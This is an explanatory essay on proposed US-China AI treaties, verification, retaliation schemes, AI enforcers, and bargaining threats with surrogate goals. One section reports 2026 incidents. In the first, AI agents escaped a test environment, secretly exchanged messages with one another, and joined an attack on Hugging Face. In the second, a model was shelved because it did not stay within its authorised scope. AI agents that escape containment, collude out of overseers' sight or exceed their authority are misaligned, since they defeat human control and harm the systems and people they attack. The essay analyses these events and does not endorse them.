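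Laboratories also have to publish how they design and train their models, although customers' conversations stay private. This makes dangerous research harder to hide and lets companies in other countries catch up. Plan A presents the catching up as a benefit, on the grounds that a large lead for any single project is dangerous. The two governments raise the limit on AI capabilities together until the mid-2030s, when they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts. They then use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

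*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares physical inspection of data centres, which could start immediately if governments let inspectors in, with devices on the chips that would report the chips' location remotely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, outlines workable ways to verify agreements but predicts severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

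The cost looks small next to what the companies already spend. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A. They report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. For a $50 billion data centre, that is $50–500 million (this reference's arithmetic).

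The other 1.5 percent of chips could still support a secret military project. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, puts its chance of success below 10 percent in its scenario, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that China might sign the treaty and cheat anyway, since slowing America down would be a gain in itself.

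Low odds of success don't deter cheating if failure carries no penalty. With a 10 percent chance of total victory and no penalty for discovery, cheating is worth 3.73 on Moorhouse's scale, slightly more than the 3.70 from an honest even split. If discovery ends the treaty and restarts an even race, cheating is worth only 2.2 (this reference's arithmetic). Whether a secret project is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how the other side responds when it finds out.

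Plan A treats the treaty as temporary. Alexander points out that the START and New START limits on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia and the US let them lapse in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, inspectors can no longer find every project. The governments therefore have perhaps a decade or two to solve alignment.

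The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if that happens. By this reference's arithmetic, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

### Data centres that a rival can destroy

A long pause creates a new danger because factories keep making chips. If the treaty then collapses, the race resumes with far more computing power than before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. In the Plan A scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken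 a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040 (this report's calculation).

Under Plan A, each power gives the other the ability to destroy its new computing power. The US builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival can bomb them without attacking anyone's homeland. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the rival. If either side cheats, it loses the machines it would need to profit from cheating. Forethought calls this arrangement Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

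The threat has to work very quickly. If inspectors need several days to notice a violation, the cheating power may by then have superintelligence, or may have copied its best model and algorithms to a safe place. It may also have sent troops to guard the data centres and secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in the chips. A third strong power complicates the arrangement further. If some European data centres are within China's reach and others within America's, neither country can stop Europe alone, and the US would have to rely on China for its own security.

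Forethought worries most that a government wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence discourages a first strike because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. The treaty, by contrast, needs a government to strike after its rival cheats, even though the rival will then destroy that government's data centres. To prevent a quick recovery, both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

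China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing the US for starting a race. By 2040 in the scenario, the US has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. Each country also keeps a reserve out of its rival's reach, and the US holds 80 percent of these reserves while China holds 8 percent. If the two countries destroyed all of each other's computing power except these reserves, America's advantage would be ten to one instead of less than two to one. China might do better to join the race.

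Forethought suggests taking the decision away from people by programming AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation. It also considers a different kind of pause, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres but let capabilities grow slowly through better software. That would leave much less hardware to fuel a sudden advance if the pause broke down. But software advances might produce models whose reasoning is harder for people to read, and secret projects could steal them more easily than hardware. Forethought leans towards starting with software, because governments could add chips later but would be reluctant to destroy valuable factories they had already built.

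### Who gains from the pause

Plan A also changes the balance of power between the countries that sign it. The US now has more computing power and better algorithms, but under Plan A, China would nearly catch up in both by 2040. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that attract China are the ones most likely to make the US refuse, while China would see a treaty that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Verification can't settle this dispute, because the two sides could agree on every fact about the data centres and still disagree about who should be ahead.

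The logarithmic model gives a rough measure of the difficulty. Suppose the US has a 90 percent chance of winning a race today but would have only a 50 percent chance if the treaty collapsed after China had caught up. To the US, racing now is worth 3.6, racing after a collapse would be worth 2, and a lasting even split would be worth 3.70. The US should sign only if it is at least 94 percent sure the treaty will last. To China, racing now is worth 0.4 and racing after a collapse would be worth 2, so it should sign even if it expects the treaty to collapse (this reference's arithmetic).

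This calculation leaves out the danger that motivates Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of their AI systems in a race. If any race has a 50 percent chance of ending that way, and both governments would find it as bad as defeat, the US needs to be only 30 percent sure that the treaty will last. If the faster race after the treaty collapsed were certain to end in loss of control, the figure would be 49 percent (this reference's arithmetic, which ignores the risk of catastrophe under the treaty itself). American support for Plan A therefore depends heavily on how dangerous American leaders think AI is, and a new president might think differently.

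### Galaxies in the epilogue

For most of the scenario, the treaty divides control over AI rather than the long-run future. Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI systems are aligned, the governments give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of force. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. The AI systems then develop superintelligence, and the epilogue turns to space. Plan A keeps this material out of its main text for fear that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

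*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* describes the arrangement critically. People receive claims to resources in space and can sell them, so those who are rich when AGI arrives can buy other people's galaxies. Universal rights apply everywhere. The arrangement might also include a waiting period before anyone may sell, distribution in stages (10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium), and a tenth reserved for people who behaved altruistically. If 10 billion people shared 4 billion galaxies equally, each would start with two fifths of a galaxy (this reference's arithmetic).

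The critic would forbid people from selling their claims to galaxies, because an owner of 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as an owner of one. A ban would prevent people from selling their claims for too little, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s. But it would also block moral trades in which people who care mainly about Earth give up distant galaxies for protection closer to home. A narrower rule could forbid only sales for money, while letting people exchange claims for other claims or for protections.

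The scenario leaves AIs to handle trade between rival value systems. Alexander expects that each country will either give its AI systems its own values or let companies and individuals choose. The systems would then settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author wrote that AI systems might by then be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, but conceded that this may be very hard to achieve. Plan A thus gives the holders of different values time and bargaining power, but sets hardly any terms for their trade.

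### Growing in step, and setting a date to renegotiate

Two powers could also try to stay evenly matched as they grow, with each retaliating if the other pulls ahead. According to Forethought, this works only if each side can see what the other has, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty served a similar purpose by limiting defences against nuclear weapons, which kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation.

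Small differences in growth rates compound. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. If they start equal, America's is about nine times as large after ten years. In Plan A, the governments prevent this by restricting AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor.

The threat of retaliation can deter a violation that brings a temporary gain, but not one that brings permanent control. If cooperation is worth 1 a year, hostility is worth 0.5, and each year counts 90 percent as much as the one before, permanent cooperation is worth 10. A power that cheats once and then faces permanent hostility gets its gain in the year it cheats plus 4.5 for the years after, so it will cooperate unless that gain is greater than 5.5. But if cheating brings permanent control worth 2 a year, cheating is worth 20, twice as much as cooperation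 (this reference's arithmetic). Patience doesn't help, because a power that cares more about future years also puts more value on its years in control. The arrangement therefore fails if either side can secretly build a technology that would give it permanent control.

The powers could instead agree on terms for a limited time, like the signatories of the Antarctic Treaty. Forethought suggests that the treaty's 30-year review clause may have made agreement possible. Such terms fail if one power pulls far ahead before the talks resume, or if both race to strengthen their positions as the date approaches. A 20-year treaty on resources would therefore be safer alongside limits like Plan A's, which aim to keep either side from pulling far ahead before the review.

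### AI systems bound to the treaty

Advanced AI might let governments make promises they can't break. Each side could give an AI system control over retaliation and design it to respond to violations even when the government would rather not. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but an AI system could answer a small violation with a small response. A government could also install a system that damages its own assets if it cheats. These systems could also make threats more credible, which is a separate danger.

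Such a system reassures a rival only if the rival can confirm what the system will do. Inspectors might approve one version while the government secretly runs another, or they might miss a hidden instruction in the version they approve. The parties then have to verify the AI that enforces the treaty instead of verifying data centres.

If both sides built the enforcer together, neither would need to inspect the other's separate system. Forethought imagines an impartial military controlled by AI systems that both countries design. If human officers ran this military, whoever captured or bribed it would control the world, whereas a jointly designed AI could in principle be easy to check and impossible to corrupt.

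*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* develops this idea (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The enforcer would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that it couldn't trust. It would leave ordinary crime and government to states. The great powers would first agree on a written list of its duties, then watch its training closely enough to be sure that nobody had inserted a hidden loyalty. Only a consensus of major powers could change its goals. Taiwan would be an obvious sticking point, and the paper concedes that China might demand an exception for it.

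This enforcer would also block early claims to space. The proposal illustrates why with an imagined treaty from 1700 that gave England all of the Milky Way outside Earth and gave the other major powers parts of Canada. Nobody today would feel bound by it, since the signatories didn't understand what they were trading and had no right to speak for later generations. Moorhouse, by contrast, wants the powers to divide future resources while they are still unsure who will win. The enforcer's rule would block that bargain, so the powers could adopt both proposals only if they limited the rule or postponed dividing space.

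Another difficulty, which a reader pointed out, is that governments today negotiate with war as a last resort, so an enforcer that bans war changes what happens when talks fail. On Earth, the parties could fall back on existing property rights, but nobody has settled rights to the galaxies. The designers would have to choose what happens to space if there is no deal, and that choice would largely determine how much each side could demand later. They might therefore have to negotiate the division of the universe before they could build the enforcer, even though the enforcer was supposed to let them postpone that negotiation.

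Trades over long distances also need local enforcement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl creates minds that feel only bliss, which Andy values, and Andy runs simulated copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, having kept his side of the deal the whole time. The essay takes up a suggestion from Plan A's supplement on space to put an AI enforcer on every probe that leaves the solar system. The enforcer would stop colonists from seizing other people's stars, and could also monitor contracts such as Earl's.

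If every enforcer had the same flaw, however, every colony would be in danger at once. Using different designs would reduce that risk but increase the chance that at least one was faulty. If each of 100 independent designs had a 0.1 percent chance of a flaw, there would be a nearly 10 percent chance that at least one was flawed (this reference's calculation). Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcers would apply only a narrow set of rules.

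### A joint laboratory and a joint AI

Goldstein and Salib (2025), cited by Forethought, propose that the major powers develop frontier AI together. Forethought compares such a merger to the early European Union, whose members combined their trade policy, competition rules and other functions partly to make war between them unthinkable. Partners who depend on the same laboratory have less reason to race. But the arrangement fails if one partner can copy the latest model, take it home and continue alone. Both countries would also need to limit their chips outside the laboratory so that neither could run a stolen model on a large scale.

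A joint laboratory could build separate systems for its owners or one system for everyone. In the discussion of Moorhouse's essay that finm started in March 2026, OscarD preferred a single system. Each country would have some influence inside a "moral parliament", a decision procedure in which representatives of different moral views bargain with one another. He thought that moral trades would be easier within one agent than between two, and that a single agent wouldn't need an outside enforcer. Will Aldred added that a united civilisation would be in a stronger position if it met aliens, as long as military strength rises faster than resources.

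Moorhouse's essay argues for keeping at least two systems so that people could compare them, the systems could compete in healthy ways, and no single autocrat could impose one set of values everywhere. OscarD worried more about conflict between the systems, including a wasteful rush for resources in space.

Whether one joint superintelligence would be safer than two independent ones depends partly on whether a bad system can destroy a good one. Assume that any superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of turning out badly, and that a bad joint system would ruin everything. With two independent systems, there is a 4 percent chance that both are bad and a 32 percent chance that exactly one is. If a good system can defend its half of the universe, two systems are safer for anyone content with half. If a bad system always defeats a good one, two systems have a 36 percent chance of ruining everything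 (this reference's arithmetic). A joint project might also lower the 20 percent risk by ending the race and giving its engineers more time.

The two sides would negotiate mainly over the parliament's voting weights instead of the division of galaxies. If the weights or the training texts favoured one side, the other would have no separate territory to retreat to. A joint AI therefore solves the commitment problem after its creation only by making its design a single decision with permanent consequences. Governments that hold some of their values sacred would find that hard to accept.

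### Agreeing not to build it yet

The two governments could halt work on superintelligence instead of designing a joint AI, as Dickens urged in the March discussion. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty along these lines. A coalition led by the US and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using safe, present-day AI. Like Plan A, the treaty relies on verification because the parties don't trust each other.

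The two plans differ in how far they let AI advance during the delay. Under Plan A, governments build far more powerful systems, keep them under guard and use them to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues would instead halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. This avoids having to control millions of expert-level systems, but gives up their help, which Kokotajlo thinks would probably be necessary to solve alignment within a decade.

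The AI Futures Project included a slower option, Plan S, which freezes AI capabilities. In a thread about it, Kokotajlo said Plan S might even be better than Plan A. Another commenter noticed that Plan S lets chip factories keep expanding, so the race could be much faster once the freeze ends. He proposed reducing the number of factories and banning research into better chips.

A research discovery can also break a halt. One participant wanted to restrict publication of AI research and keep Chinese officials constantly in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that if researchers found a way to run superintelligence on modest hardware, both governments would know about it, and each could use it without the other noticing. The treaty would then survive only if both governments feared the technology too much to use it even in secret.

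A halt alone does not solve the original commitment problem, since either power might still expect to dominate when the halt ends. The powers could agree at the start on how to share future resources, but they would need a way to enforce that agreement afterwards.

### AI enforcers and the record of 2026

Many of these mechanisms need AI that does what the treaty says and nothing more. In 2026, developers had trouble keeping AI systems within limits. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

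The incident is relevant to Plan A, in which AI systems from different companies and countries watch one another inside sealed data centres. That safeguard works only if the systems don't cooperate with one another. OpenAI's agents shared a developer, so they may have been more likely to cooperate than rival systems would be. But they also communicated in a way their developers hadn't intended, which sealed data centres are supposed to prevent.

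In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A treaty enforcer would need to stay within its scope reliably, because one that exceeded its authority could destroy a country's data centres by mistake or take power for itself. The decision also shows that a company can act on such a fault before release if tests reveal it.

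Neither case proves that reliable enforcers are impossible. Companies trained these systems quickly and for commercial use, whereas the designers of an enforcer could spend years on a system with a narrow job. But an enforcer would have to be extremely reliable. If two powers each had an AI system that could destroy the other's data centres without human approval, and each system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm every year, there would be an 18 percent chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years. Reducing that to 1 percent would require cutting each system's annual chance of a false alarm to 0.05 percent (this reference's arithmetic).

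Timing is also a problem. The case for a deal is strongest early, but Forethought concedes that the tools for monitoring and enforcing it would then be relatively untested. For the first years, the powers would have to rely mainly on human inspectors, limits on chips and the ability to shut down each other's data centres. They could hand tasks over to AI systems only as those systems proved reliable.

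### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks are still far from any of these treaties. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters reported. In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

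An incident channel could help prevent one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. It doesn't give either country a share of future resources or a way to check the other's data centres. The dialogue could take up such questions later, but announcing a forum for talks doesn't commit the countries to discuss dividing anything.

Kokotajlo envisions a much closer relationship, which he compares to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when the two countries' staffs coordinated constantly even though Soviet agents were spying on the American atomic bomb project. Under Plan A, hundreds of officials in each government would be in continuous contact. He now thinks the US should start by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones even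 before the two governments had agreed on anything.

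## Threats that turn bargaining into a loss

An AI system that can make a government keep a treaty can also make it carry out a threat. In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn that threats could undo much of what groups with different values would gain from bargaining. In their example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If Bob refuses, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

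### Telling a threat from an offer

Bob's consent doesn't distinguish a threat from a trade, because he may agree to either. Suppose he would value the world at 100 if he and Alice had never met. Alice demands resources worth 30 to him and threatens a harm that would make the world worth 50 less to him. He ends up with 70 if he complies and 50 if he refuses, so he complies. If she instead offers him something worth 50 to him in exchange for the same resources, he ends up with 120 if he accepts and 100 if he refuses, so he accepts. Only the threat leaves him worse off than if they had never met, and it does so whether he complies or refuses (this reference's arithmetic).

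The line between a trade and a threat is less clear when one person pays another to refrain from harm. Suppose Alice runs a farm that treats animals badly because this is profitable, and Bob pays her to close it. She would have run the farm even if they had never met, so Bob is better off than in that case and the payment is a trade. But if Alice had never existed, the farm wouldn't exist either, and Bob would be better off than he is after paying her. A world where Alice had "never been in the picture" could mean either case. The first comparison seems more useful, because under the second, every factory owner who accepts money to install a filter would be making a threat.

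This test depends on Alice's reasons, which Bob can't observe. She might keep 100 animals for profit and another 50 only because she expects him to pay for each one she gives up. Paying for the 100 is a trade and paying for the 50 is extortion, but Bob can't tell the two groups apart. Ord called this problem counterfactual trust.

Ecuador's request for money to leave the Yasuní oil in the ground was an ordinary offer rather than a threat, because Ecuador wanted the income from the oil and drilled when the money didn't arrive. If donors had paid, though, another government might have announced drilling plans it didn't otherwise want, hoping to be paid to drop them.

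Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about this, because by threatening to cause harm she can usually put more pressure on him for the same sacrifice.

### Why small amounts matter

An executed threat is harm that someone inflicts because the threatened party did not give in. Suppose executed threats use 1 percent of all resources, in the most harmful way possible. If harm and good weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources produce no good and one because they produce harm. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if a unit of harm weighs as much as 100 units of good, the good adds up to 99 and the harm to 100, so the whole future is worse than nothing.

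The weight of 100 is much higher than the 4 to 10 that MacAskill favours in his draft work. The same threats would leave the future with 95 percent of its maximum value at a weight of 4, and 89 percent at a weight of 10 (this reference's arithmetic). However, harm may also take fewer resources to produce than good. If harm counts 10 times as much as good and takes a tenth of the resources to produce, each unit of resources spent on harm cancels 100 units spent on good.

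Threats can also do great harm when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Someone who gives up 10 percent of their remaining resources at each demand has about 12 percent left after 20 demands (this reference's arithmetic).

### Which moral views lose most

MacAskill and Moorhouse work out what executed threats would mean for different moral views, assuming these threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources. The table shows whether they think the future would still be mostly great, meaning it achieves most of the value it could have had.

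| Moral view | Harms don't weigh heavily | Harms weigh heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, goods and harms summed together | Likely | Unlikely |
| Ceiling on value, goods and harms judged separately | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| No ceiling on value | Uncertain | Unlikely |

Suppose a party gets nearly all the value it can from one good galaxy. If executed threats use 1 percent of the 4 billion reachable galaxies, 40 million galaxies produce harm. A party that adds up good and harm before applying its ceiling on value may hardly notice, because the other 3.96 billion galaxies can more than make up for the harm. A party that judges good and harm separately can't offset the harm. If it places no limit on how bad things can get, and counts one galaxy of harm as heavily as one of good, the harm outweighs the most good it could have by about 40 million to one (this reference's arithmetic).

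If a view needs few resources to reach its maximum value, and its minimum is as far below zero as its maximum is above, the future would probably reach both, for a total value of zero at best. So some of the parties that gain most from dividing the galaxies, because they need so little, also have the most to lose from threats.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that without value-destroying threats, compromise would fall short only for linear views, on which value has no upper limit. Since they are very unsure which view is right, they conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices.

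### Commitment helps the threatener too

Once Bob has refused to pay, mistreating the animals would only leave Alice worse off. If she can still change her mind, she will probably drop the threat, so Bob can ignore it. She therefore needs a way to commit herself in advance to carrying it out.

Suppose his payment would be worth 30 units to her and she would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. If she can commit to carrying it out, threatening him is profitable on average when the chance that he will pay is above one in seven. At one in five, she gains 2 units on average, although four out of five such threats end in cruelty. If she would lose 60 by carrying out the threat, the chance would have to be above two in three (this reference's arithmetic).

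If superintelligence makes contracts impossible to break, Alice could also make her threat impossible to withdraw, and Bob could bind himself never to pay. If Bob commits first and Alice knows it, she has no reason to threaten him, but if she commits first, paying is his best option. Both therefore have a reason to commit quickly, and if each does so before learning what the other has done, Alice is certain to carry out her threat and the animals will suffer.

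### Refusing to pay, and outlawing threats

Bob could adopt a policy of never giving in. In the example where he loses 30 by giving in and 50 if the threat is carried out, this policy is better than always giving in if it deters more than 40 percent of threats. But if he would lose 3,000 from the harm, the policy has to deter more than 99 percent (this reference's arithmetic). Those who most fear a harm therefore find it hardest to refuse. However, this calculation overstates the case for giving in, because it ignores the further threats that a reputation for giving in would attract.

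Tobias Baumann adds in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a firm refusal may invite punishment. Threateners lose income when victims commit to not paying, so they might hurt anyone who makes such a commitment, to discourage others. He still thinks refusal might prove valuable. But someone who refuses everything that looks like a threat may also turn down good trades.

Laws could help deter threats. Most legal systems already punish threats of violence, and many let people out of contracts they signed under duress. But the law still permits a good deal of pressure. For example, Bob may legally ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that no legal system has drawn the line in a way that rules out value-destroying threats, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw. They also doubt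 that all parties would accept such a system and keep to it. A party that gains from making threats, and whose own values are hard to threaten, would only lose from a ban.

A ban on cruelty in every region would avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether an owner was cruel for profit or for leverage, but it would protect only the values the negotiators thought to list.

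### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann proposes a way to make threats harmless if they happen. Bob could give the AI system that negotiates for him a surrogate goal, an extra aim that means nothing to him. Baumann's example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the system dislikes the sphere as much as Bob dislikes the mistreatment of animals, Alice can threaten to make one instead of threatening to mistreat animals. She has the same chance of getting paid, but if the system refuses and she carries out the threat, she makes a useless metal sphere and no animals are mistreated. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year.

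A surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortion, since Bob may still hand over resources. It also has to meet several conditions:

- Alice has to believe that the system really cares about the sphere. Otherwise she will threaten the animals as before.
- The surrogate must not distort ordinary decisions, which is why Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs. He also suggests a goal that applies only when someone makes a threat, but then the system has to tell threats from trades.
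- Alice must not be able to increase the pressure by threatening the animals as well. If the system dislikes larger spheres more, she can raise the stakes by making the sphere bigger.
- Threatening the surrogate should be about as attractive as threatening the original goal. If it is less attractive, Alice won't switch, and if it is more attractive, Bob will face more threats.

The last condition is hard to meet because Bob doesn't know Alice's costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who privately knows how much each kind of threat would damage her reputation or provoke third parties. Bob could make the surrogate a more tempting target to ensure that Alice switches to it, but that would encourage extortion. Costs can also change, for example if better mining makes platinum cheap. And if many people care about the same animals but choose different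 surrogates, Alice may go back to threatening the animals because that pressures all of these people at once.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. In one of their examples, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob wants his AI agent to respond the same way if she threatens to burn the $100 instead. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with matching pairs of threats and tried several ways of getting language models to treat both threats in a pair alike.

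Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Training it further on examples of the desired responses (fine-tuning) worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate steps. In the first step, the model checks for a threat to burn money. It then rewrites that threat as the ordinary threat, and finally answers the rewritten version without seeing the original.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, to check whether the models now put too much weight on saving it. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9.

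These experiments address only part of the problem. They used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and let them only give in or refuse. The threats were also fixed texts, so the results don't show whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real and target it.

### Making a clash less damaging

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the rules of a conflict that leaves nobody worse off however the conflict turns out. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the general idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), for people who let representatives bargain for them. The parties don't have to agree on who would have won, and disagreement about that often prevents a settlement.

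*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Both could agree to swerve, but a driver who expects the other to give way would refuse. Instead, they agree in advance on an outcome for each combination of "dare" and "swerve". Each driver then writes one of the two words on a piece of paper, they reveal their choices together, and they carry out the agreed outcome. In the table, the first player's payoff comes first.

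| Choices | Original game | Game on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the game on paper is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This halves all the differences between payoffs, so neither player has a reason to play differently. In one equilibrium, each player dares a sixth of the time in both games, but the average payoff rises from about 2.7 in the original game to 3.8 in the game on paper (this reference's arithmetic).

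The extra value comes from a third option in the original game, in which the second player concedes completely, giving the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this alone, but will agree to it if the first gives back part of the gain. If both write "dare", a lottery decides between a real clash and both swerving. For the average payoff to be −2, the clash must have a 5-in-12 chance (this reference's arithmetic), so the scheme makes disaster rarer but doesn't rule it out.

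If the players can't concede completely, their payoffs already add up to 6 in every outcome except a clash, so there is nothing extra to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a claim to an outsider. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will avoid the clash but pay the outsider 24 units, which leaves them as badly off as a clash would. The outsider pays for this claim in advance, and the players share the money. No real clash takes place, but two superpowers might struggle to find an outsider who could make them pay.

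Enforcement is a more general weakness. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme requires each side to see how the other's representative makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, think this is unattainable when the decisions happen in people's minds. They prefer promises that others can check afterwards, and apply the idea to two countries that both claim a sea passage opened by melting ice. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce such promises. No court can force a great power to honour the outcome of a theoretical game, so an AGI settlement would need its own enforcer.

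AI systems may be easier to inspect than people. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers programs that can read each other's code. Each has an instruction to replace a clash with a better outcome, but only if the other has a compatible instruction. Several improvements may be possible, and each side will prefer the one that favours it. If they can't agree, the original conflict remains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in simulated games that allowing payments makes safe improvements much more common but also tends to make it harder to agree on one.

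### Whether anyone would carry out such threats

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often threats like Alice's would occur, and the "small but meaningful fraction" of resources is an assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that they haven't studied the question closely, despite its importance, and cite only two earlier works. Learning about the subject can sometimes make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to share what they find. This caution is understandable, but it means outsiders can't check how serious the danger is.

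There is good reason to expect executed threats to be rare, because carrying one out leaves both sides worse off at that point. Tomasik cites Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated deal to a fight, and the same reasoning applies here. If Alice knew that Bob would refuse, she wouldn't threaten him, and if Bob knew that she would carry out the threat, he would often give in. Advanced AI systems that could predict each other accurately might therefore avoid most executed threats. Safe Pareto improvements would also be available to them, and both sides would have a reason to use them.

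Good prediction doesn't remove every motive to carry out threats. Suppose Alice threatens 100 people, each payment is worth 30 to her, and carrying out a threat costs her 5. If one person refuses, carrying out that threat may persuade the other 99 to pay her a total of 2,970 (this reference's arithmetic). She could therefore find it worthwhile even if she knew in advance that this person would refuse. Two well-informed parties can also both commit to standing firm because each expects the other to back down. If prediction makes threats more successful, Bob loses more of his resources even though fewer animals suffer.

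Bargaining over values also makes it easier to target threats. To get a good moral trade, Bob has to tell others what he cares about and how much he would give up for it, and a threatener can use the same information against him. If he keeps it secret, he is harder to threaten, but he misses trades that would have helped the animals.
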